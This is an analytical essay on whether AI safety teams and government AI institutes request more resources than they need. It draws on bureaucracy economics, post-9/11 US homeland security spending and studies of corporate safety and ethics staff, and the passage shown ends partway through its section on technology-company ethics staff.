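# Do AI safety teams ask for more than they need? Incentives and resources of safety units in AI companies and governments

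## Why a safety unit might ask for more than it needs

A safety unit is a team, office or agency whose stated job is to find or reduce the risks of AI. Some belong to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI has had a Superalignment team and a Preparedness team, and Anthropic also has safety staff. Others belong to governments, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. Evaluators outside both, such as the nonprofit METR, do much of the same work, but they still tend to adapt to whoever controls the money and access they depend on. Sociologists call this resource dependence.

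All of these units need things that somebody else controls. They ask for staff, compute (the processing capacity used to train, run and test models) and access to unreleased models. They also ask for time to finish their tests before a release, and sometimes for a veto over it. A unit's sponsor is whoever decides on these requests, whether a chief executive, a board, a ministry, a legislature or a donor.

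A safety unit can cost a developer more than its budget shows, because the budget includes only staff and compute. Delaying a product launch at the unit's request may cost the developer far more than the salaries of the people who asked for the delay. A sponsor can also be generous with money but reluctant to grant time.

Safety units might ask for more than they need, as people have long suspected public offices of doing. Economists have formalized this suspicion. The opposite worry is that sponsors, who have products to ship or deficits to close, give safety units too little.

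### What counts as need

Neither worry means much without a definition of need. The useful definition of a safety unit's need is the level of resources at which the last dollar spent reduces expected harm by one dollar. Expected harm is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a certain AI failure would cost $50 billion, and one more engineer costs $500,000 a year. If her work lowers the chance of the failure that year by one in 100,000, it is worth exactly what she costs. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, it is worth $50,000, and the unit has already hired too many people. If it lowers the chance by one in 10,000, it is worth $5 million, and the unit should be hiring fast. Nobody can measure probabilities that finely, but the definition still shows that useful work can exceed need if it costs more than the harm it prevents, and that enormous stakes justify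 a request only if the work also lowers the chance of failure enough.

How much safety work is enough also depends on whose harm is counted. A chief executive will weigh lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation, but much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who never dealt with the company. A unit that asks for what it needs to protect the public may therefore seem to the executive to be asking for more than it needs.

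### Niskanen's budget-maximising bureau

The standard argument that public offices grow too large comes from Niskanen's *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), which makes two assumptions. The first is that the head of a bureau seeks the largest total budget, as long as it covers the cost of what the bureau has promised to deliver. The second is that the bureau exchanges its whole output for a whole budget instead of selling by the unit, which gives it the power of a monopolist who can make an all-or-nothing offer.

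Niskanen did not mean the first assumption cynically. He argued that officials' salary, perks, reputation, power and ease of making changes all rise with the budget. He thought budget maximising was a fair proxy even for the aims of officials who care little about pay and a lot about the public interest. This matters for AI because many safety staff are plainly sincere, and people who believe their work prevents a catastrophe have a better reason to want more of it than people who want personal benefits.

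A small example shows the mechanism. Let Q be the number of evaluations a unit completes, where an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The sponsor values Q evaluations at

V = 20Q − Q²

and they cost

C = 12Q.

The first evaluation is worth 19 to the sponsor, the second 17, the third 15, the fourth 13 and the fifth 11. Each costs 12, so the sponsor should buy four. Together they cost 48 and are worth 64, a surplus of 16. If these values match the real reduction in harm, four is also the number the unit needs.

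The unit's head knows what an evaluation costs, and the sponsor does not. The head also knows the most the sponsor would pay for any given amount of work. The head makes an all-or-nothing offer of eight evaluations for 96. Eight evaluations are worth 160 − 64 = 96 to the sponsor, who accepts because the deal is no worse than having no safety work at all. The head would like to offer more, since the sponsor's valuation peaks at 100 for ten evaluations, but ten would cost 120 and the unit could not deliver them. Eight is the largest number of evaluations whose cost the sponsor's payment would cover.

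The unit has doubled its budget, and the surplus is gone. Evaluations five to eight cost 48 but are worth only 32, and this loss of 16 cancels the gain from the first four. No audit would catch this, because the unit runs its eight evaluations at the lowest possible cost and the waste comes entirely from running too many.

If each evaluation instead costs 6, the best number is seven. The head can now offer ten evaluations for 100, the peak of the sponsor's valuation, while the work costs only 60. Niskanen called the remaining 40 "fat". An analyst looking for it should expect no help from the bureau, which gains nothing by knowing or revealing its minimum costs. In Niskanen's own numerical example, with rising costs, a competitive industry produces 100 units, a private monopoly 50 and a bureau about 167.

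Two of Niskanen's other remarks could also apply to AI safety. He expected bureaus to spend much of their effort on promotion, citing a public "need" or a military "requirement" that somebody must meet whatever the cost. He also thought that reformers make things worse when they merge bureaus that do similar work, because this removes a rival that might do the work for less. In his later book, he concluded that most bureaus are too large, grow too fast and exploit their sponsors.

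### A sponsor who bargains

Much of this depends on the package offer. Conybeare's *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* pointed out that the result holds only if the bureau can practise perfect price discrimination, charging its sponsor the most it would pay for each successive piece of output. Miller and Moe (1983) put the objection in political terms in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, arguing that Niskanen's legislature gives the bureau a schedule of everything it would be willing to pay and then lets the bureau choose, whereas real legislatures make the final decision themselves.

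They kept Niskanen's curves and his assumption that officials want the largest budget they can get, but changed the bargaining. The sponsor now pays a flat price for each piece of output. In one version, the sponsor first reveals how much it would buy at every price, and then the bureau names the price. With the numbers above, a sponsor facing price p buys (20 − p)/2 evaluations. A head who claims that each evaluation costs 14 sells three and collects 42. A head who gives the true cost of 12 sells four and collects 48. Naming a price of 10 would bring in 50, but the five evaluations would cost 60 to run. So the head tells the truth, and the sponsor gets the four evaluations it should have.

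In the other version, the sponsor conceals its demand, and the bureau must first state how much it will deliver at each price. An official who wants the biggest budget at any given price promises as much output as that price will cover. The promises therefore reveal the bureau's true costs, and the sponsor can choose the combination of price and output that suits it best.

| Arrangement | Output, cost 12 | Budget | Sponsor's gain | Output, cost 6 | Budget | Sponsor's gain |
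|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 4 | 48 | 16 | 7 | 42 | 49 |
| Niskanen's package offer | 8 | 96 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Miller and Moe, sponsor reveals demand | 4 | 48 | 16 | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| Miller and Moe, sponsor conceals demand | 4 | 48 | 16 | 7 | 42 | 49 |

In the entry for cheap evaluations under a sponsor who reveals its demand, the head claims a cost of 10 per evaluation when the true cost is 6, collects 50 and delivers five evaluations. The right number, seven, would have cost only 42. A safety unit can therefore get more money than it needs and still do too little work in the same year.

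Miller and Moe conceded that their ideal conditions were unrealistic, though no more so than those of perfect competition. Niskanen had defended his passive legislature by saying that committees full of enthusiasts for a bureau's work push big budgets through. Miller and Moe answered that, if this was true, the way the legislature organises itself was to blame rather than the bureau. Similarly, a safety unit whose requests go to a board member who cares about little besides safety will do better than one whose requests go to the finance department, whatever its staff want.

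Other work gives the sponsor more ways to counter the bureau. Claar (1998), in *An Incentive-Compatibility Approach to the Problem of Monitoring a Bureau*, drops the package offer and requires the bureau to report a cost per unit of output. The thesis *The sponsor strikes back* works out how a sponsor can gain by understating its demand, either through deception or by publicly committing to a lower figure. If a sponsor follows this advice when funding safety, outsiders can't tell whether it is bargaining hard or doesn't care about safety.

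In an AI company, costs are probably the easier part for the funder to check. The developer pays the engineers and runs the computers, so its chief executive can find out roughly what a safety team's work costs. The chief executive also sets the agenda, so the team is hardly in a position to make an all-or-nothing offer. A ministry that funds a new technical institute knows less about costs, and a donor may know even less.

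The value of the work is harder to check than its cost, because the sponsor often has to rely on the unit's own account of the danger. Suppose the sponsor knows that each evaluation truly costs 12 and pays per evaluation, but the unit has persuaded it that V = 24Q − Q². The sponsor then buys six evaluations for 72. Their true value is 84, so its gain falls from 16 to 12, and checking costs would not reveal why. A sponsor that underestimates the value by as much, believing that V = 16Q − Q², buys two evaluations for 24 and also gains 12. A company may also use this lower value without being mistaken, if it counts only the harm it would have to pay for. A unit that keeps asking that company for four evaluations is asking for exactly what the public needs.

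### What the head of a unit wants

Niskanen's first assumption has been disputed as much as his second. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, compares two officials. Abe has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, while Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie. On this argument, officials should want the surplus, which is the gap between their budget and the lowest cost at which they could do what they promised.

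Niskanen himself moved in this direction. *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (The Monkey Cage, 2013) recounts that he was bothered by a result of his model: in the most common case, bureaus produced too much but did so efficiently. In 1975 he revised the model so that officials seek income and perks, which depend both on output and on how far the budget exceeds the minimum cost of producing that output.

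The difference matters a great deal in the computer simulation in *An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics* (Bendor and Moe, 1985). The simulated agency enforces consumer protection rules. A legislature of 101 members changes its budget by up to 10 percent each period, and consumers and businesses reward or punish the members for how they vote. Each participant repeats what worked last time and reverses what did not, without calculating the best move.

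In the version of the model where consumers notice their taxes, an agency that cares only about its budget ends up with a budget of 210 and an enforcement level of 178. It can't push further because more enforcement would mobilize business, and legislators would then gain support by cutting the budget. The balance between the two interest groups sets this limit, which can still be above the social optimum if that balance is off. If the agency also values slack, meaning money it can spend on something other than enforcement, its budget rises to 1,509 while enforcement falls to 87. Legislators control only the budget, so they raise it when enforcement is low, which rewards the agency for letting enforcement fall.

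Oversight helps in Bendor and Moe's model, where pro-consumer legislators harass the agency whenever a bigger budget has produced less enforcement. An agency that wants both budget and slack then delivers 170 units of enforcement on a budget of 382, which is nearly all the enforcement at almost twice the price.

Two other runs of the simulation are more relevant to safety units. An agency that wants only strong enforcement, and neither money nor slack, delivers 174 on a budget of 197, which is less than the pure budget maximiser spends. An agency whose own policy preference favours business delivers 101 on a budget of 1,473. If safety teams behave like these simulated agencies, a sincere team saves its sponsor money, and a team whose head would rather not find anything costs almost as much as one whose head wants slack.

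This is only a simulation, and its results are sensitive to the agency's first random move. The budget maximiser behaved well because that move happened to increase efficiency. The legislature would have raised the budget anyway, but the raise seemed to be a reward for efficiency. When the first move reduced efficiency instead, the same agency, with the same motives, finished with a budget of 1,485 and enforcement of 56.

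The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy also assumes that officials are self-interested, but not that they want bigger bureaus. In his bureau-shaping theory, senior officials want interesting, high-status work close to the centre of power, and they will reorganise a bureau to get it. They may hand routine tasks to contractors or subordinate agencies and accept a smaller budget in return. The pattern varies by agency. In *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, Dunleavy (2019) writes that top officials in defence may oversupply, while those in welfare let queues form or cut too deeply. He also allows that some organisations have missions so specific that they attract only people who believe in them.

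Unlike Niskanen's official, a bureau-shaper in charge of a safety unit would ask for a few excellent colleagues, plenty of compute and the freedom to choose problems. They would hand dull work to somebody else or leave it undone, such as rerunning the same tests on each minor release. The temptation to avoid such work is stronger where careers depend on output that others can count, such as published papers. The unit could then have too much research and too little testing, and an outsider could not detect either from its total budget.

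The evidence has not clearly supported bureau shaping. *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000) drew on interviews with 77 senior British officials, 51 of them retired, about the creation of separate executive agencies from 1988. The theory implies that senior civil servants prefer policy advice to management, that they encouraged the reform, and that it freed them from managing. The interviews supported none of these claims very well. Politicians had driven the change, some officials liked management, and senior officials ended up doing more of it than before. Dunleavy could reply that people misremember or dress up their motives, which is why he worked from budget data. Even so, the interviewees came mostly from the top grades, the people the theory describes.

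The evidence for budget maximising is also weak. *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects appraisals and tests of Niskanen's model, including Kiewiet's quantitative work in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*. Research has not confirmed the model's central prediction, that government departments steadily add staff and money, and in many countries the reverse has happened. Members of the US Senior Executive Service, the top layer of federal managers, want less spending than the public does in most broad categories, including those their own departments handle. Miller and Moe cite several studies from the 1970s that helped Niskanen's reputation by finding bureaus less efficient than private suppliers, but a bureau can be inefficient without being too large.

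None of this quite refutes the claim about motives. A department can shrink because a determined government overruled an official who was asking for more, and a manager's general views on public spending are weak evidence about next year's request. But the record does undermine the inference that officials who ask for more will get it. For safety units, that is the inference that needs checking in each case.

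### Why prevention is hard to observe

All the bargaining solutions assume that the sponsor can at least count what it receives. In his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe their outputs and outcomes. Outputs are what an agency's staff do, such as running tests, writing reports and making inspections. Outcomes are what changes in the world as a result, such as harm avoided. Managers can observe both in what Wilson called a production agency, such as one that collects taxes. In a craft agency, such as an army at war, they can observe outcomes but not outputs. In a procedural agency, they can observe outputs but not outcomes. Wilson's example was an army in peacetime, when managers can watch the drills but don't know whether they would win a battle. In a coping agency, such as a school system, managers can't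 observe either very well.

Scholars used this typology for decades before anyone measured it systematically. Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, coded more than 20,000 stated objectives of US federal agencies from 2000 to 2012 by whether an agency could achieve the objective through its own work or depended on other people and outside conditions. They found, as Wilson had suggested, that political appointments hurt performance in the agencies with more observable outcomes. So the typology seems to capture a real difference between agencies, at least in their outcomes, the only part of it they measured.

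Most safety units are probably like a peacetime army, in that sponsors can see the work but can't easily measure the harm it prevents. They can count evaluations and read reports, but a year without a disaster could mean that the unit did its job, that there was no danger, or that everyone was lucky. The problem is worse when accidents are rare. If the chance of a serious accident is 2 percent a year without a safety unit, and a superb unit halves it, the probability of ten years without one is about 90 percent with the unit and 82 percent without it. A sponsor would therefore learn almost nothing from ten quiet years about whether to renew the budget.

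Some safety work is easier for outsiders to judge. If a unit finds a way to make a model give dangerous instructions, and engineers fix the flaw, anyone can try the attack again to see whether it still works. This is close to production in Wilson's sense. By contrast, outsiders can't judge the daily work of long-range research on controlling future systems or, for many years, its results. One unit may do both kinds of work, and its head will find the first easier to justify to a sponsor who wants numbers, even where the second would prevent more harm.

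The oversight that rescued the agency in Bendor and Moe's simulation also works less well when a unit's job is to prevent accidents. Legislators in the simulation learned from consumers and firms that enforcement had fallen, but a safety unit's overseers get no such complaints when it prevents fewer accidents than it could have.

### Three rival predictions

If Niskanen's account holds for AI, safety units ask for more than they need and get it. Sponsors would grant close to what the units request, learn about the danger mainly from the units, and gain little from the latest budget increases. Evidence of this would include idle compute, evaluations that repeat earlier ones, and posts that could be cut without changing what the unit finds. A large budget would not prove this, because a large unit can still do valuable work with its last dollar.

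The bargaining models also allow for a stronger sponsor, which leads to a second prediction, that the unit asks for resources and is refused. In that case, there should be a gap between what the unit requested and what it was granted, or between what was publicly promised and what arrived. There should also be specific consequences, such as a test that staff designed but could not run, or a release that went ahead before they had finished their work. A refusal alone doesn't prove that the unit has too little, because a sensible sponsor would also refuse a padded request. It therefore matters what the missing resources would have done and whether anyone outside the unit thought they were worth having.

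The third prediction is that the unit exists mainly for show. Organisation theorists use the word decoupling for an organisation that keeps a visible policy or team while its daily practice goes on as before. Funding is a poor guide to whether this is happening, since a sponsor may pay generously for a team that reassures customers and regulators, as long as the team never delays anything. A better test is how the developer responds to a finding that would be expensive to act on. If it postpones the release, changes the model or drops the product, the unit is not just for show. If it does nothing on several such occasions, the unit probably is for show, however good its reports. The test can't be applied to a unit that has never had such a finding.

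Different predictions can fit the same unit, depending on the resource, so it makes sense to ask about each resource separately. For example, a company might grant every request for staff but refuse the compute those people need and ignore what they say about release dates.

A growing budget is the fact outsiders can most easily find, but it is compatible with all three. In the example above, a unit's budget rises from 48 to 72 if new models have become more dangerous, so that the value of evaluations really is 24Q − Q² and the need has gone from four to six. The accounts look the same if the danger has not changed and the unit has exaggerated it. A developer whose total spending has tripled could also present this increase as a success, even though the unit's share of that spending has halved. And in Bendor and Moe's simulation, some of the largest budgets went to agencies that did very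 little.

Even in Niskanen's model, growth alone does not show that a bureau is asking for more than it needs. When demand rises and unit costs stay constant, the bureau in his model grows by twice as much as it should, so one could detect the excess by comparing its growth with the growth in need. For a safety unit, that comparison requires an estimate of the danger from someone whose budget does not depend on the estimate.

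## US homeland security after 2001

US spending on homeland security has had an outside check of this kind. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011), a political scientist and an engineer working at universities, calculated how much terrorism the country would have had to face to justify the extra spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (9/11). They concluded that the country had spent far too much. That doesn't settle whether the security agencies had asked for too much, because other people also wanted the money spent.

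### How the agencies grew

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in November 2001. It also required federal employees to inspect airline passengers, bags and cargo, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transportation Security*. A year later, Congress moved TSA into a new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which got most of its staff from older agencies in March 2003.

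The president at first opposed creating a department of homeland security. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* that he changed his mind partly to avoid losing a major legislative battle and partly to advance domestic priorities unrelated to security. The agencies he moved into the department received new security duties but no additional budget, so they had to take resources from their older work. On this account, security suffered because the president used the department for his own ends.

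TSA, by contrast, started from nothing. *Capping Screeners* (2004), an article in the trade magazine Government Executive, reports that TSA had 200 screeners in April 2002, 44,000 that November and 55,600 in March 2003.

DHS's budget grew more slowly. It rose 37 percent in 15 years, from $37.6 billion in fiscal 2004 to $51.5 billion in 2019, based on the Congressional Research Service's *Trends in the Timing and Size of DHS Appropriations* (2019). In between, it reached $48.3 billion in 2010 and fell to $42.6 billion in 2013 after automatic cuts. These figures are in constant 2019 dollars and exclude the disaster relief fund, which jumps after major hurricanes. The steepest rise came earlier and was spread across the whole government. Mueller and Stewart put federal homeland security spending in all departments at $20.1 billion in 2001 and $75 billion in 2009.

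### TSA's request and the cap on staff

At a hearing in June 2002, TSA said it needed nearly 65,000 people. According to Government Executive's *Purse strings to tighten for Transportation Security Administration* (2002), TSA had not yet given Congress a detailed justification for its budget requests. Harold Rogers, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled its funding, refused to go above 45,000. The request seems to have been somewhat larger than TSA needed, since its head, John Magaw, told the hearing that he meant to have the airlines check tickets, a job for which the agency had planned to hire 1,430 people.

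But the request also followed from Congress's instructions to put federal screeners in every airport within a year and to screen all checked baggage. Government Executive's *Aviation security agency imposes hiring freeze* (2002) reported that by September TSA's estimate had risen to 67,000 and that the agency had stopped hiring to stay under the cap. Despite the freeze, TSA had hired and deployed about 65,000 people by the end of 2002, almost exactly the number it had asked for in June, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Cole (2003), writing on the military news site StrategyPage, claimed that TSA was getting around the cap with "temporary" workers on two-year contracts.

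TSA eventually cut its workforce to meet Congress's cap on screeners. It removed 6,000 screeners by September 2003, for an expected saving of $300 million according to Government Executive's *Factoids* (2003), and was down to 45,000 by January 2004. The agency then said that the cap was not too low, despite widespread reports of staff shortages. The screeners' union, AFGE, disagreed for years. In *Finally, Some Real Solutions to Long Airport Lines*, it blamed long queues on the cap and on Congress's use of $1.2 billion a year in airline security fees for other purposes. A union has its own reasons to want more members, but AFGE could point to 6,000 fewer screeners and 15 percent more passengers than in 2011. Neither side had calculated how much an extra screener reduced the danger.

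### The break-even method

Mueller and Stewart avoid having to estimate the chance of an attack. They ask how high it would have to be for the spending to pay for itself. Let p be the yearly probability of a successful attack without the security measures, L the loss from one attack, r the share of the risk that the measures remove, and C their yearly cost. Then

Benefit = p × L × r.

The measures break even when this equals C. Since p × r is the amount by which they lower the yearly probability of an attack,

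required fall in probability = C / L

and the probability without the measures must have been at least

p = C / (L × r).

For C, they use $75 billion, the increase in yearly spending since 2001. This consists of $50 billion in federal homeland security spending, $15 billion in intelligence spending and $10 billion from state and local governments. They assume that older measures and a more watchful public had already removed 50 percent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percent of the original risk, leaving 5 percent.

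In the worst case considered, a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal in New York costs $5 trillion. The new spending must lower the yearly probability of such an explosion by 75/5,000, or 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.45 gives a starting probability of 3.3 percent a year, or one explosion every 30 years. For small attacks, C / L is greater than one, so it must be read as a number of attacks per year.

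| Loss from one attack | Attacks the new spending must avert | Attacks without old or new protection |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 750 a year | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 75 a year | 167 a year |
| $5 billion (upper limit for London, 2005) | 15 a year | 33 a year |
| $200 billion (9/11) | 3 in 8 years | 5 in 6 years |
| $5 trillion (nuclear, Grand Central) | 1 in 67 years | 1 in 30 years |

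Their main finding, in the first row, is 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, each about as bad as the failed Times Square bombing of 2010 might have been. They say the new spending would have to stop all of these, but on their own assumptions older measures and public vigilance would stop 833 and the new spending would stop 750. That is still about two a day, far more than the United States has ever faced, so the correction doesn't justify the spending.

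Most of their other choices make the spending look more worthwhile. They leave out passengers' lost time, private security costs and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and $100 million is a high estimate for a small attack. The assumed 45 percent is also generous. They quote Michael Sheehan, a former head of counterterrorism in New York City, who thought the big budget increases had added little to security.

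One of their supporting arguments is weaker. In 2009 a typical firm paid $9,541 a year to insure a $303 million property against terrorism, which implies a yearly risk of less than one in 30,000. But the federal government was sharing insurers' losses by then, so the premium may understate the risk.

The method evaluates the $75 billion as a whole, so it can't show which parts were worth buying, and Mueller and Stewart accept that some measures may have been. If the new spending prevented one attack on the scale of London every two years or so, it returned about three cents on the dollar. Even in Niskanen's model, a bureau's sponsor never pays more than the work is worth to him. So if the estimate is roughly right, Congress either misjudged the danger or was buying something besides safety.

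### What the official reviewers found

Official reviewers repeatedly said that DHS could not show what the money achieved, though they did not say that the total was too high. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that the department's models of natural disasters were near the state of the art. It found none of the department's other risk methods adequate for making decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability.

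GAO's clearest case was a TSA programme in which officers watched passengers for signs of stress or deception. TSA had spent about $900 million on it since 2007. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) reviewed analyses covering more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from such behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. DHS rejected GAO's advice to limit funding. Congress then withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters until the agency produced evidence. TSA later offered 178 sources, but 175 of them contained no valid evidence for its behavioural indicators. It ended the programme in 2017 and moved about 2,660 staff to ordinary screening.

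In another case, DHS spent more than $200 million on advanced radiation monitors before dropping them in 2011. GAO had warned that an updated cost-benefit analysis might not justify them.

These cases come closest to showing an agency that wanted more than it needed. Even here, stopping it required an auditor with no stake in the programme and a legislature willing to withhold money, and the behaviour programme still ran for a decade.

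### Why the spending grew

Mueller and Stewart give much of the blame to political incentives. They cite the journalist James Fallows, who observed that a politician who backs more security can never be proved wrong. If no attack follows, the politician can say the measures worked, and if one does, that the country should have done more. A politician who wants to spend less gets no credit for years without an attack and all the blame if one happens. Officials and experts face the same incentives, since they rarely have to answer for predicting a disaster that never came.

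Something similar happened at TSA in 2015, after undercover investigators smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 95 percent of tests. The agency then asked to keep about 600 security staff it had planned to cut, according to The Washington Times (2015). The request may have been sensible, since a failing checkpoint may need more people. But TSA probably would not have asked for fewer staff if the tests had gone well.

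Fear of blame encourages threat inflation, or presenting a danger as larger or more likely than the evidence supports. After 9/11, intelligence estimates put the number of al-Qaeda operatives in the United States at up to 5,000. By 2005 the FBI had found no true al-Qaeda cell in the country, but its director told the public that he was very concerned about what the bureau was not seeing.

DHS's scoring of possible targets had a similar bias. It often added a score of up to 80 for a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack to a score of up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A bridge that scored 75 and 0 would rank above an office building that scored 50 and 20, even though the bridge had no chance of being attacked. Multiplying the two scores would have ranked the bridge last.

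Legislators sometimes wanted more than the agencies did. In 2007 Congress required the scanning of every US-bound shipping container at a foreign port. The Congressional Budget Office's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* estimated that the cheaper of two ways to comply would cost $12 billion to $22 billion over ten years. The homeland security secretary told a committee that screening everything would not make the country completely secure, as Transport Topics' *Napolitano Says DHS Will Not Meet Deadline to Screen All Freight* reported, whereas an agency that wanted the largest possible budget would have welcomed the requirement. DHS kept postponing the deadline, and FreightWaves' *U.S. lawmakers say with new technology, it's time to inspect all inbound* described a third waiver. Yet when GAO asked for a cost-benefit study, which might have settled the argument, DHS replied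 that the study would burden its resources.

Congress was therefore divided as a sponsor, since its members voted for sweeping duties while Rogers's subcommittee resisted paying for the staff. The evidence that contractors drove the growth is weaker. The department's inspector general (Roth 2016) criticised TSA's oversight of its equipment maintenance contracts, but poor oversight doesn't show that suppliers created the demand.

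### Replies to Mueller and Stewart

Defenders of the spending can argue that deterrence can't be seen. Air marshals cost about $800 million in fiscal 2015, and GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that TSA had no data on whether they deterred anyone, although officials called deterrence one of their main contributions. GAO also noted, in a passage quoted in Truthout's *Government Watchdog Questions Value of Post-9/11 Travel Security Measures*, that adding marshals may at some point bring diminishing returns. Finding that point would amount to finding how many marshals are needed. TSA later studied how attackers change targets in response to security, and GAO closed its recommendation.

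The 45 percent in the break-even formula already includes deterrence, but attacks may be rare only because of the spending. Mueller and Stewart answer that the measures would have to prevent more than 3,000 deaths a year for the risk without them to approach what regulators usually consider unacceptable. All the plots exposed since 9/11 would have killed far fewer people, even if every one had succeeded, though these don't include plots that nobody dared to start. In the Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough*, Mueller adds that terrorists deterred by airport security could have attacked restaurants or sports events instead, and very few did. This is a good argument about checkpoints but is less convincing about police and intelligence work, which can stop a plotter whatever the target.

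Losses may also be larger than Mueller and Stewart assume. The National Research Council complained that DHS paid little attention to an attack's wider economic effects or to changes in people's behaviour, which may be what terrorists most want. The spending also breaks even if a nuclear attack every 30 years is realistic. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who believes this should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism rather than on general protection. I find no good answer to that in the budget figures, since most of the money went on much smaller threats.

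Public fear does harm too, so a measure that calms people has some value even if it stops no attacks. After 9/11, fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra screening led travellers to drive instead, and about 2,300 more people died on the roads by the end of 2003. But if each dollar of the new spending bought three cents' worth of safety, reassurance would have to be worth the other $73 billion a year, or roughly $235 per American, for the spending to break even. Security measures also caused some of the harm, since airport delays still led people to drive, resulting in an estimated 500 or more deaths a year. Officials who warned of imminent attacks also added to the fear that the spending was supposed to relieve.

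### What carries over to AI safety units

A new AI safety unit shares several of these problems. It can cite either a quiet year or a failed test as a reason for more staff. It may also have to hire quickly, before anyone knows what the staff will achieve. If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny fall in its probability will justify almost any budget under the break-even formula, so a sponsor needs to ask whether the money would go towards preventing that loss. A later section applies the formula to an AI request.

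Mueller and Stewart had decades of data about terrorist attacks, and they could reasonably ask why terrorists would suddenly become much more capable. But AI models do become more capable from year to year, so a short record without disasters is weaker evidence about the next few years.

US homeland security and AI safety units differ most in their sponsors' incentives. After 9/11, members of Congress and the president feared blame for doing too little, while taxpayers and passengers bore most of the burden of doing too much. In an AI company, a delayed release hurts the chief executive immediately, so the same fear of blame can push the safety budget down. Ministers who fund a government unit don't lose sales when it delays a product, but they may want the investment that AI companies bring. A serious accident could make them as eager to spend as Congress was in 2001, and the American record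 suggests that they would then approve large sums before anyone had shown what the spending would achieve.

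## Safety, ethics and red-team specialists inside companies

Few safety specialists in companies have had a sponsor as eager as Congress was after 2001. Most also lack line authority, meaning they can't give orders to the people who do the company's main work. They advise, test and write procedures, and managers with production targets decide how much of that work to use. Researchers have interviewed and observed these specialists in energy and construction companies, and more recently in technology companies. The researchers learned little about budgets but a lot about how specialists spend their time, what they ask for and what managers refuse.

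### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) points out that companies often treat safety work and the safety of work as the same thing. Safety work is any activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as an audit or a training day, while the safety of work is the prevention of injury. In Wilson's terms, the first is an output and the second is an outcome.

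Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mainly a performance, though it may also prevent injuries. Social safety work spreads the belief that the company cares about safety. Demonstrated safety work reassures outsiders, such as regulators and clients. Administrative safety work produces and runs procedures, and physical safety work changes the workplace itself, for example by putting a guard on a machine. Staff can be sincere even if most of this work is a performance. A company needs its clients' confidence, and an audit can win it without making anyone safer.

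*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) studied safety professionals in their daily work. The professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and found physical safety work hard to do within their organisations. They often couldn't name an objective for their tasks, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Provan, Dekker and Rae interviewed safety professionals at an energy company for *Benefactor or burden* (2018). The interviewees described contradictory roles, and had to rely on personal influence in some situations and formal authority in others.

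A task may be useful even if the specialist doing it can't say what it is for. But if the sponsor doesn't know either, neither can judge whether another hour of it is worthwhile, so their department may be too large or too small.

### Why procedures pile up

In 2018 Drew Rae and several colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities done in the name of safety that don't make operational work safer. Lingard quotes their definition in *What is safety clutter, really?* Clutter can arise when two activities do the same job, when people apply a rule for one dangerous task to harmless ones, or when a procedure is more detailed than the work requires.

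Clutter accumulates because adding a rule is easier than removing one. None of the organisations that Rae and his colleagues studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity, according to a passage quoted by the software vendor myosh. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes more recent research that found the same imbalance in construction. Companies readily added requirements after accidents or under outside pressure, and often applied them far beyond the setting of the original accident. Some old practices survived from habit, and others rested on false assumptions, such as the idea that a company's total recorded injuries reliably indicate its risk of serious ones.

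Fear of blame probably explains much of this, as it did with homeland security spending. A manager who adds a form after an accident can show that they responded, and other people have to fill it in. If a manager later abolishes the form, they must explain that decision after the next accident, even if the form would not have prevented it.

A little arithmetic shows how far this can go. Suppose a company adds A rules a year and removes a share r of those it already has. The number of rules stops growing when additions equal removals, which happens at

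S = A / r.

A company that adds ten rules a year and removes 5 percent of the existing ones annually will eventually have 200 rules. If it removed 20 percent, it would have 50. Safety work can therefore exceed need even if nobody is seeking a larger department or budget. Much of the extra work falls on employees outside the safety department, which may be short of staff even while the company follows too many of its procedures.

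Still, proving that a procedure is clutter can be as hard as proving that it works. A form that looks pointless to everyone on a building site might prevent a rare accident. Regulators may also require the form, since they often inspect management systems instead of the work itself. Comcare, an Australian government agency for workplace safety, ran a session on the evidence for this indirect pressure.

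### Ethics staff in technology companies

Technology companies began hiring many ethics specialists after a series of scandals, including Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in political campaigns. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, call these specialists "ethics owners", because in companies someone who "owns" a project is responsible for it across departments. They interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California, and also drew on their own fieldwork. Nearly all interviewees said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed.

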